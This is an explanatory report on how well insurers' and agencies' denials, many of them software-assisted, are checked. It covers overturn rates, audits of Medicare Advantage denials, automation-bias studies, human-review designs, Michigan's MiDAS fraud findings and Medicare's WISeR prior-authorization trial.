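The moderation formula depends on the second reviewer having the same evidence as the first and applying the same standard. These conditions often hold for a deleted photo, but the main difficulty in applying the formula to insurers is that they often don't both hold for an insurance claim.

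Suppose Dana's insurer refuses her scan because the request doesn't mention that her knee locks. Her doctor sends the missing page and the insurer approves the scan. Agarwal and colleagues would treat this as a new decision, so the reversal would count toward e. Connole (2026), in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general had ignored missing information as a frequent cause of reversals. KFF also accepts that missing documents could explain some of the high overturn rates. But none of these sources gives a count, so e could be 10% or 70%.

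Whether the first refusal was wrong depends on what we want to measure. Dana's plan covered the scan all along, so the insurer wrongfully denied her, even though it acted on an incomplete file. A count of patients who missed out on covered care should include her, but a test of the insurer's reviewers or software should probably leave her out, because they may have applied the rules correctly to the file they had. The same data can therefore support a higher minimum for wrongful denials than for reviewers' mistakes. She drops out of both counts only if her knee started locking after the refusal.

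An insurer may also reverse a denial that it still thinks was right. In Medicare Advantage, an appeal that the insurer rejects goes automatically to an independent reviewer. If that reviewer disagrees with the insurer, the decision counts against the plan's star rating, its official quality score. KFF suggests that insurers may prefer to grant the appeal themselves, since so few people appeal.

UnitedHealth's figures make this plausible, since it received 42% of the nursing facility appeals and reversed 99.7% of those denials. An insurer that grants nearly every appeal isn't separating good appeals from bad ones, so its overturn rate shows little about how many of its denials were wrong. This hardly excuses the insurer, because if everyone who appeals wins, its denials stop only the people who don't appeal.

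Insurers can also wrongly reject appeals, which makes the calculated minimum too low. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% at Humana to 86% at another insurer. Humana may have made better initial decisions, or it may have been harder to persuade on appeal.

According to KFF, one proposal in Congress would penalize insurers whose denials are overturned too often on appeal. An insurer could comply by denying claims more accurately or just by rejecting more appeals, which is a reason to be careful about using overturn rates as a target.

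### How large would e have to be?

Since nobody knows e, Agarwal and colleagues recommend working out how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose a regulator decided that no more than 5% of an insurer's denials may be wrong. The 5% is only an assumption, because the paper's method needs a target and there is no such standard for insurers. The break-even value is:

e = 1 − 5% / (R / D)

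For all Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, that is 1 − 5/9.3, or about 46%. If fewer than 46% of the reversals were for reasons other than an admitted error, the insurers as a group missed the target. If more were, we can't tell from these figures whether they met it. New records could easily account for half of the reversals, so the figures are weak evidence that the insurers missed the target.

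The nursing facility figures are stronger, with a break-even value of 71%. Even if none of UnitedHealth's reversals was an admission of error, the other 18 insurers still overturned about 91% of the denials that their members appealed. Nearly half of those reversals would also have to be something other than admissions of error before the minimum for the whole group fell to 5%, which is possible but a lot to assume.

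For marketplace claims there is no break-even value, since the minimum is far below 5% even if every reversal admits an error.

Insurers could replace most of this guesswork by recording why they reversed each denial. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed this to Connole. Her categories would distinguish between denials that were wrong from the start and denials reversed after a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition. The requirement seems easy to meet, because whoever grants an appeal presumably knows the reason.

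### What audits of the records found

An audit of randomly chosen denials, like Meta's re-review of removed posts, doesn't depend on who appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports one such audit. The office sampled 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019. According to a legal summary co-written by Pandya, 247 and 183 of these, respectively, were eligible for the audit. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians read the medical records in some cases.

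The reviewers found that 13% of the prior authorization denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the payment denials were for claims that met both those rules and the insurer's own billing rules. Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports a projected 1,631 wrong prior authorization denials out of nearly 12,300 that week, or almost 85,000 over a year at the same rate.

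The review covered only 247 cases, so the margin of error is about four percentage points if they are treated as a simple random sample. The true share of wrong prior authorization denials was probably between 9% and 17%.

Appeals data for the same year fit this estimate. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials, and insurers overturned more than eight in ten of those, so the minimum share of denials that were wrong (if e is zero) was between 6% and 7.5%. The audit's 13% is about twice as high, as expected if appeals caught only some of the errors. If the two sets of figures are comparable, 6% to 8% of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. That is far below the overturn rate of more than 80%, so an overturn rate can be a very poor estimate of how many unappealed denials are wrong.

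The audit is also good evidence that most Medicare Advantage denials are right under Medicare's rules. It can't show that nH Predict is accurate, because it covered every type of care, and a sample this small could easily miss a much higher error rate for nursing facilities. One of the mistakes it found involved a patient with infected skin and pressure ulcers who couldn't walk. According to APTA (2022), a physical therapists' association, the insurer refused a nursing facility because it thought care at home would be enough. The insurer later reversed the decision.

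Another mistake was plainly a software fault. An insurer's system had the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapist, so it treated the therapist as out of network. The insurer noticed only when the inspector general asked for the data. Such a fault could affect every claim the therapist sends, but an overturn rate wouldn't reveal it if the therapist's office assumed the insurer was right and didn't appeal.

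The inspector general's 2026 reports on nursing facilities and hospitals count denials and appeals but don't include a review like this. The office plans an in-depth review of sampled case files, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026). Such a review would also provide evidence about e. If auditors looked at the June 2024 nursing facility denials and found only 8% wrong, while insurers had reversed 17%, then more than half of the reversals could not have been admissions of error, unless the auditors were mistaken.

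Until then, the differences between insurers are some evidence of error. For long-term care hospitals, CVS denied 80% of requests, while the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's plans denied 8%. Unless their patients were very different, at least one of them was probably making a lot of mistakes, but it isn't obvious which. The inspector general says no particular denial rate is "expected or correct". A low denial rate can mean many wrongful approvals. AHIP points out that the inspector general's office estimated in 2018 that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that wasn't reasonable and necessary.

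### Why 80.7% became 67%

In March 2026 insurers had to publish prior authorization results on their own websites for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them and calculated an overturn rate of 67% for Medicare Advantage in 2025. The rate for 2024 was 80.7%, but KFF had to calculate the two figures differently, so the drop doesn't show that denials became more accurate or that insurers became less willing to reverse wrong ones.

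The 80.7% covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and comes from counts of appeals. The 67% excludes prescription drugs and covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, in plans with 69% of all Medicare Advantage members. Insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them, so KFF weighted each plan's percentage by its number of members.

The weighting alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. The first gets 10,000 appeals and grants 90% of them, and the second gets 1,000 and grants 40%. Together they grant 9,400 of 11,000 appeals, or 85%. The average of their two rates, weighted by membership, is 65%.

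Something like this probably happened with Kaiser Permanente, which runs its own hospitals and gets few prior authorization requests. In 2024 its members appealed only 1.6% of denials, so Kaiser had little effect on the 80.7%. Its 40% overturn rate counted for much more in 2025 because it has so many members. Centene's overturn rate, at the other end, barely changed. It was 95.5% in 2024 and 93% in 2025, according to KFF's 2024 analysis and Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* (2026). Overturn rates may still have really declined at some insurers, but we can't tell from the public figures by how much.

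For the same reason, nobody can calculate a minimum error rate for 2025. If patients again appealed 11.5% of denials, an overturn rate of 67% would put the minimum at 7.7%, but that appeal rate is a guess. A proposed federal rule would make insurers publish the counts.

The new reports also give overturn rates of 47% for private Medicaid plans and 43% for marketplace prior authorization. These plans don't have to automatically send the appeals they reject to an independent reviewer, so they have less reason than Medicare Advantage plans to reverse a denial. Their lower overturn rates therefore don't show that they make better decisions.

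### Software or people?

None of these figures separates automated denials from human ones. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) comes closest, because it breaks down the nursing facility requests by who handled them. naviHealth denied 14%, insurers' own staff 11% and other contractors 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

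LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, treats the 97% as a measure of how often contractors' algorithms and AI tools are wrong. Like the complaint, this mistakenly ignores the denials that nobody appealed, and it also assumes that software made the decisions. If, as UnitedHealth says, coordinators have not used nH Predict for prior authorization since May 2023, the tool played no part in the June 2024 denials, and the 97% reflects naviHealth's reviewers or policies instead.

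The difference between 14% and 11% is also hard to interpret. Insurers may send contractors more difficult cases, or contractors may follow stricter instructions. And there is no reason to think the insurers' own staff worked without software.

A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved and denied using technology such as AI. That would be an improvement, provided the rules specify how to count a denial that software recommended and a doctor signed.

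## Does human review catch the errors?

Insurers often answer criticism of their software by saying that a medical professional makes the final decision on every denial. How much this protects patients depends on what the professional does. Suppose software recommends refusing Dana's knee scan because the request form doesn't mention that her knee locks. One doctor opens her chart, finds the line about the locking knee and approves the scan. Another doctor sees the recommendation in a list of 50 and clicks "confirm" without opening her chart. Both insurers can truthfully say that a doctor made the final decision.

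When a reviewer agrees with the software 98% of the time, it is hard to tell from an insurer's statistics whether the software is right that often or the reviewer isn't reading the files. An insurer could find out by mixing in some files where it already knows the recommendation is wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. It could also compare the decisions of reviewers who see the recommendation with those of reviewers who don't. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI hiring tools, suggests this comparison for recruiters.

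### How long a real review takes

Patients allege that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny 300,000 claims in two months, spending 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials would have taken 100 hours in total, or two and a half weeks of work for one doctor. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 320 hours in two months, so Cigna would have needed about 78 reviewers.

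Five minutes is a low estimate for one review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state where experienced caseworkers took almost five minutes to double-check just the household's income on an application for food benefits. Checking more of the application took about seven and a half minutes. In a study described below, therapists who audited mental health records took almost nine minutes per note. At that pace, Cigna would have needed about 137 reviewers to check its denials.

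Whether human review is too expensive depends on what the insurer is refusing. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a five-minute review costs $12.50. The insurer might do better to pay for a cheap blood test than to review it, but $12.50 is very little compared with the roughly $11,000 that CVS estimated it saved on each denied hospital admission. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024. Spending half an hour on each would take about 1,000 full-time reviewers across the industry, so cost is a poor reason for not reading the files.

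### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may accept the software's recommendation without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

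| Radiologists | Right rating when the suggestion was right | Right rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong in more than half of the cases with misleading suggestions. The researchers made these suggestions up, so the figures don't show how often radiologists make mistakes by following a real product's advice.

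Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 doctors, those who saw error-free recommendations from a language model scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14 percentage points. Both groups had advice, so some of the gap may come from the good advice helping one group rather than the bad advice hurting the other.

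The study closest to claims review followed ten licensed therapists who audit patient notes for Headway, a large network of mental health providers. They pass or fail each note on each of 13 points, such as whether it records the patient's history of trauma. In August 2025 Headway began showing them a language model's answer and its reasons before they decided. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* (McLeod, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,711 notes from before the change with 2,677 from after it.

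The average pass rate rose by only about 2%, but the changes for individual auditors ranged from a 35% drop to a 35% rise. The large shifts were on points where auditors agreed with the AI at least 90% of the time. For example, they passed far fewer treatment plans and agreed with the AI about almost all of them. The auditors may have been deferring to the AI, or it may have shown them things they used to miss. Nobody independently checked which answers were right, so we can't tell which explanation is correct. The audits had no effect on payment, and the auditors had no targets for failing notes.

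The time per note fell from 8.77 minutes to 8.06. That is a small saving, and it suggests that the auditors were still reading.

Some evidence is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomized trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. They found clinically significant "hallucinations", or made-up details, in 6.5% of its responses. According to the paper, the cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and the combination of doctor and AI led to fewer errors overall. (The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out inventions that they didn't notice.)

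*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests why results differ so much. Many of the studies that found automation bias used online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and knew nothing about their tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, but it makes sense that people check more carefully when they know the subject and have a reason to care.

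Insurers' reviewers do know the subject, at least when they are clinicians, but they may have less reason to check. STAT reported that naviHealth staff risked their jobs if they departed from the software's forecasts. None of the experiments described here put participants under that kind of pressure.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Public benefits provide a rare comparison between decisions that software made alone and decisions that involved people. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a program called MiDAS to find people who had cheated on unemployment benefits. It decided many cases automatically and referred others to an investigator. After an outcry, the state reviewed every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results, and the numbers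 in the last row are calculated from its percentages.

| | Software alone | Software, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the state reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gave a higher figure of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, but 44% of them still were, which is a terrible error rate for accusations of fraud. Some of the difference may be due to the investigators, but the state didn't choose their cases at random, so they may have had easier ones.

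The reasons for the reversals explain why staff didn't do better. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 cases with some staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. If a man earns $6,000 in January, then loses his job and claims benefits in February, his wages average about $460 a week over the 13-week quarter, so he appears to have been working while he claimed.

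The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages. The practice accounted for about 34% of all the cases reviewed (72% of 47.5%), and other causes accounted for about 13%. The staff may have been careful, but they followed the agency's method, which was wrong. Similarly, if an insurer's list of reasons for a knee MRI leaves out locking knees, a careful nurse who works from the list will refuse Dana's scan, just as the software did.

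In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. An investigator ought to be better at judging intent than a program that compares wage records.

### Four ways to use reviewers

An insurer can have people decide every denial, check a random sample, check the cases where the software's confidence score is lowest, or review a denial only when the patient appeals. The table applies each design to 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong, matching the 13% that the health department's inspector general found in a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019.

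The other inputs are assumptions. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong denials they look at, the rate Chohlas-Wood assumes for errors that software has flagged. Half of the wrong denials are among the 200 with the software's lowest confidence scores. Seventy-five patients appeal, which is close to the actual appeal rate in 2019, and all of them were wrongly denied.

| Who reviews what | Denials reviewed | Wrong denials corrected | Wrong denials left |
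|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every denial | 1,000 | 104 | 26 |
| A person checks a random 5% | 50 | 5 | 125 |
| A person checks the least certain 20% | 200 | 52 | 78 |
| A person reviews only on appeal | 75 | 60 | 70 |

### A person decides every denial

Having reviewers decide every denial leaves the fewest mistakes, provided that they judge each case themselves. If they caught only 20% of the wrong recommendations, as the inexperienced radiologists did, they would correct 26 of the 130. The reviewers in the last row correct more than twice as many by reviewing 75 files. An insurer that has a doctor sign all 1,000 denials could therefore protect fewer patients than one that takes appeals seriously.

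Long runs of correct recommendations probably make this worse. In the example, a reviewer sees almost seven correct denials for every wrong one, and can get used to agreeing. More accurate software would lengthen these runs. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer could go a day without seeing a mistake, and might well miss the next one.

Reviewers also introduce mistakes. If they wrongly approved 5% of the 870 requests that the software was right to refuse, the plan would pay for about 44 services it didn't cover. Many people would accept that in return for 104 corrected denials, but a count of the corrections alone wouldn't include the wrong approvals.

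### A person checks a random sample

Reviewing a random sample of denials corrects very few errors directly, because most wrong denials aren't in the sample. It is mainly useful for measuring how many decisions are wrong and finding out why. A sample of 1,000 denials would measure an error rate of 13% to within about two percentage points, and at five minutes per file, one reviewer could finish it in about two weeks. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* reports that Taiwan's national health insurer usually selects a random 2–5% of claims for professional review.

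The best test of this design had disappointing results. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disabilities. Its roughly 90 judges used to decide about 50,000 cases a year, or more than 500 each. From 2003 to 2016, a team of staff attorneys checked a random 5–10% of the judges' draft decisions and wrote to the judge about any legal error they found, so that the judge could fix it before the decision went out. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared the checked decisions with the rest, using data on nearly 600,000 cases.

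The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed decisions or how often the court sent them back to the Board. Cases were selected for checking at random, so differences in their difficulty can't explain this. Judges may have taken more care with every case because any draft might be checked, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

The researchers blame the way the Board measured itself. It told Congress that between 91% and 95% of its decisions were accurate, and it got that figure from the same checks. Each error that the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, the Board counted errors in an "extremely deferential" way. When the attorneys passed a decision and the veteran appealed anyway, the court sent it back nearly three-fourths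 of the time. (Like an insurer's overturn rate, this figure covers only the decisions that people appealed.)

David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, came to suspect that "our work was not benefiting veterans". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that the Board still hadn't fully assessed the causes of its common errors.

The study is evidence about quality control rather than AI, because no software made these decisions. But an insurer that audits its own denials has the same conflict of interest, with more money at stake. An audit is more likely to help if outsiders decide what counts as an error and the insurer traces each error to its cause. If Michigan's agency had checked 100 of its fraud findings in 2013 and asked an outsider about the averaged wages, it might have avoided thousands of false accusations.

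### A person checks the least certain cases

Checking doubtful cases makes good use of scarce reviewers if the software can identify those cases. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this on the records of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Cancer drug researchers need to know how many separate courses, or "lines", of treatment a patient has had. Counting them can take judgment, because a patient who restarts two drugs may be returning from a planned break or may have relapsed.

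The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decide at each change of drugs whether a new line of treatment had begun. Compared with decisions clinicians had already made, the model got 56 of 780 wrong, or 7%. But patients had nearly six decisions each, so roughly 30% of patients had at least one error. The researchers then simulated clinicians correcting one batch of patients after another, and measured how many patients the clinicians had to review before only 5% of all patients still had an error.

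| Which patients clinicians review first | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| Patients in random order | 81.9% |
| Those where the model says it is least confident | 62.2% |
| Those with the least support from clinicians' past decisions | 44.6% |
| Those the model really got wrong (impossible in practice) | 29.8% |

The figure for random order is close to what you would expect from simple arithmetic. If 30% of patients have an error and clinicians review 83% of all patients in random order, about 5% of patients (30% × 17%) will have an error and not be reviewed.

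The model's own confidence was a weak guide because it rated itself at least 8 out of 10 on 96% of its decisions. The better method keeps a tally of how often clinicians have overturned the model on similar decisions:

chance that a decision is wrong = (e + 4p) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and p is a starting estimate based on how clinicians usually decide such cases. If p is 10% and clinicians have overturned 3 out of 16, the chance of an error is 3.4/20, or 17%. Before any reviews, the chance of an error is 10%. The method multiplies the chances that each of a patient's decisions is right to get the chance that the whole record is free of errors. A patient with five decisions, each 83% likely to be right, has a 39% chance of an error-free record and goes near the front of the queue.

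A real team would have to review more than 44.6% of patients, because it wouldn't know when the true error rate reached 5%. It would have to rely on the method's estimate, which erred on the safe side by being too high. In the typical simulation, the estimate didn't fall to 5% until clinicians had reviewed 56% of patients, and by then the true rate was 2.1%.

The bigger problem for insurance is that the simulation treats clinicians' decisions as correct, as CVS did when it tested its approval model. If reviewers tend to make the same mistake as the software, they will rarely overturn the denials it causes, and the method will send those denials to the back of the queue.

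A model's confidence can also be useless for choosing which cases to review. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated human review of diagnosis codes that software had assigned to hospital stays. They measured how much each review strategy reduced coding errors, giving more weight to codes that tend to appear in expensive cases. Reviewing the 20% of stays with the least certain codes cut weighted errors by 19.7%, no better than the 20.0% from a random choice. Choosing the stays with the most money at risk cut them by 43.2%, or by 30.2% if reviewers missed three errors in ten.

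A strategy that targets expensive mistakes will do well on a score measured in money, but this one also had the best ordinary accuracy. An insurer could use the same idea to protect patients and rank denials by how much harm a mistake would do. Dana's week in a rehabilitation facility would then be reviewed before a cheap drug test, even if the software's confidence in both denials were equal.

Content moderation provides some support for ranking cases this way. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested AI models on 540,000 tweets that people had labeled. None of the models was accurate enough to remove hate speech by itself, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so a moderator who started with those would find far more than one who picked tweets at random. An insurer could similarly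 use a model to rank its denials by how likely they are to be wrong.

Software can also withhold predictions that are too uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who judged three cases alone and then six with an AI's help. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or only those that weren't too uncertain. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). Perhaps some of them took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

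Human review may work better when reviewers know where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated two ways to catch mistakes in food benefits before the state pays them. In the first, a statistical model ranks applications by risk and caseworkers search them for errors. In the second, a language model also points to a specific problem, such as a wage that doesn't match the pay stub. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using both in the simulation. That result depends on several guesses, including that checking a flagged problem takes five minutes and searching one part of an application takes ten. Nobody has tried the combination on real applications.

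The language model in that simulation can't flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned. Checking only the least certain cases also misses errors caused by missing information. If the page about Dana's locking knee never reached the insurer, nothing in the file looks doubtful, so the software will refuse her scan without marking the case for review.

### A person reviews only on appeal

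Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, argue that software should usually decide first and that people should step in only if somebody appeals. This saves experts' time for the cases that need it. The person who appeals can also supply facts that the software didn't have, which a reviewer who merely confirms its output would never see. In their example, a program that ranks patients for kidney transplants partly by their distance from the donor might treat someone in Hawaii unfairly because Hawaii is far from everywhere else. A human reviewer could make an exception.

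Research suggests that involving people from the start can make decisions worse, because human judges are less reliable than algorithms and may focus on the wrong things. People trust a decision more when they have a chance to contest it.

Reviewing denials on appeal is more efficient than reviewing every denial. In the table of designs, reviewers on appeal correct 60 wrong denials by reading 75 files, while reviewers who decide every denial read 1,000 files to correct 104. Patients are good at finding errors because they know their own condition.

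But most patients never appeal, which can leave many errors uncorrected. In Michigan, people took 4,955 fraud findings through the appeals process. When the state reviewed the other 62,784, it reversed about 44,000 of them, or about nine for every finding that had gone through appeal.

According to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), MiDAS sent its questions to an online mailbox that many people had no reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. They then had 30 days to appeal before the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

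Cohen and colleagues accept that people may not use an appeals process just because it exists. They suggest free "appeal assistants", similar to public defenders, and payments for people who win. They also suggest ways to limit appeals, such as charging a fee or letting reviewers choose which ones to hear. In health insurance, where so few people appeal already, these limits would mostly protect wrong denials, though they might make sense for a court with too many weak cases. Cohen and colleagues present no data of their own and say there is little direct evidence comparing these designs.

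Reviewing decisions only on appeal is easiest to defend when the patient will certainly hear about the decision, understands it and can wait for a new one. A dispute over the bill for Dana's scan fits these conditions much better than a decision to stop paying for her rehabilitation on Friday.

### What a reviewer needs

Mello and colleagues call the weak version of human review "toothless". They write that insurance staff often work under extreme time pressure and may not know enough about AI to spot its mistakes. Stanford Health Policy summarizes their worry as a lack of "time, expertise, and incentives". *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reaches nearly the same conclusion about hiring, that a human reviewer is weak protection without the time, information and authority to correct the system.

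Reviewers need the full record because software can mislead them by leaving things out. If a program summarizes Dana's forty-page chart as "knee pain, two weeks of therapy", a careful doctor who reads only the summary will refuse the scan. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the rest without an AI-generated summary and recommendation, even if this saves less time.

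This would prevent the software from steering the reviewer, but a tired nurse with five minutes to read forty pages may miss the line about the locking knee, which a good language model would find. One possible compromise is to have the model list the relevant passages for and against approval, with page numbers and no recommendation. Another is to show reviewers the AI's view only after they have recorded their own. The studies above didn't test either idea on insurance claims.

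Authority means the reviewer can approve the care without asking a manager. An insurer can formally give its doctors this authority and still punish them for using it. Mello and colleagues worry that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. If a doctor's bonus falls whenever she disagrees with the software, she will learn to agree with it. Judging her by how often an independent audit supports her decisions would be fairer, though the veterans' Board shows how easily an organization can skew such a measure in its own favor.

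### The case against human reviewers

Human reviewers are inconsistent even without software to mislead them. Chen and colleagues cite research in which professional coders agreed on as few as 60–80% of complex cases. Reviewers who judge medical necessity may well disagree more, since coding is supposed to be more mechanical.

In *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?*, Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) propose training AI on the decisions of expert panels that include patients. The software would read the doctor's notes along with the coded data, and a public body would certify it by testing it on cases that national experts had already judged. They think this would probably be more accurate and consistent than the current process, where reviewers have to follow rigid rules until a case is deep into an appeal.

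This is a reasonable hope, and language models have improved greatly since 2023. An insurer that trained its software on an independent panel's decisions would also avoid copying its own old mistakes. But the proposal did not include a trial, and since it keeps human oversight and appeals, it supports improving the software and the rules more than removing people.

Human review is also slow, and most patients who wait for a nurse's decision are eventually approved. Mello and colleagues therefore favor automating approvals when a request clearly meets the plan's rules. If the software wrongly approves Dana's scan, the plan loses about $500 and she has a scan she may not have needed, but if it wrongly refuses, she may go without care she needs. Some unnecessary treatments are dangerous, but insurers have good reason to look for wrongful approvals themselves.

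Automatic approvals could also free up time to review other requests more carefully. Suppose a nurse has 500 minutes for 100 requests, five minutes each. If software approves the 80 clearest ones, she has 25 minutes for each of the other 20, which is enough to read a chart properly and call the doctor. But the insurer could instead give her 80 more files. She would also know that the software had not approved any of the files on her desk, and might treat that as a reason to refuse them.

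## What has Medicare's trial of AI-assisted review shown?

Traditional Medicare has long paid for most treatments without requiring doctors to get approval first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-year trial of a different approach, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Private technology companies use AI to help review certain treatments. The trial is easier to study than most insurers' systems because CMS publishes its rules and a lawsuit has forced it to release internal records.

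### What the trial covers

WISeR applies to 13 types of service. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain. The others include some knee and neck surgery, implanted nerve stimulators, and skin substitutes, which doctors apply to wounds that won't heal. CMS postponed adding two more services, including deep brain stimulation.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency chose services with public coverage rules and a history of fraud, waste or unnecessary use, and left out emergencies. The trial adds a check, before treatment or before payment, that the patient meets Medicare's existing coverage rules, which it doesn't change. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the chosen services in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

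### From request to decision

Suppose Dana's father lives in Texas, has traditional Medicare and needs an epidural injection for a herniated disk. His doctor can either ask for prior authorization or give the injection first and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays.

To get approval before treatment, the doctor's office sends a request and the supporting records to Cohere Health, the vendor for Texas, or to the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims, which forwards them to Cohere. CMS wants software to approve requests automatically wherever possible, but a licensed clinician has to review every refusal. The vendor has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the vendor's clinicians.

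If the doctor treats Dana's father first, the regional contractor holds the claim while a clinician at the vendor reviews it. He gets his injection sooner, but the doctor may not get paid. CMS describes prior authorization as optional, while the Senate Finance Committee's *Resolution to Provide for Congressional Disapproval of CMMI WISeR Model* (2026), a briefing that makes the Democrats' case, calls the trial "effectively mandatory". The Democrats have a point, since a doctor can choose when the review happens but can't avoid it. (CMS has planned an exemption for doctors whose requests consistently meet the rules.)

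Patients and doctors keep their usual right to appeal a denied claim, but there is no claim until someone gives the injection. If Dana's father can't risk paying for it himself, his practical option is to have the doctor resubmit the request.

### What a vendor earns from a refusal

The vendor receives a share of the money that Medicare saves when it refuses a treatment. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts with the average amount that Medicare spends on the service in that region. CMS then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the vendor's quality score, which measures how accurate and timely its decisions are. In simplified form:

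payment for a refusal = B × s × q

B is the regional average, s is the vendor's share after the discount, and q is the quality adjustment. CMS said publicly that it would financially penalize vendors for inappropriate denials. But EFF, which sued for the records, reports that under an internal guide, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. For a vendor that scores badly, q would then be between 0.90 and 0.95.

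Medicare pays an average of $17,200 for implanted nerve stimulator services, according to KFF. Assuming, for illustration, that the vendor's share is 10%, it would earn $1,720 from a refusal if it had a good quality score and $1,548 if it received the largest cut.

A vendor with 1,000 paid refusals would therefore earn $1.72 million at full rates. If it became less accurate and took the 10% cut, it would need 1,112 paid refusals to earn slightly more than that. About 11% more paid refusals would offset the largest cut, and about 5% more would offset the smallest, whatever the share or price.

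Other rules discourage wrongful refusals more strongly. CMS doesn't pay the vendor for a refusal that the vendor reverses after a resubmission or that the doctor overturns on appeal. It pays the vendor only once per patient for a given service, and the vendor bears the cost of reviewing every resubmission. CMS can also withhold payments or remove a vendor from the trial.

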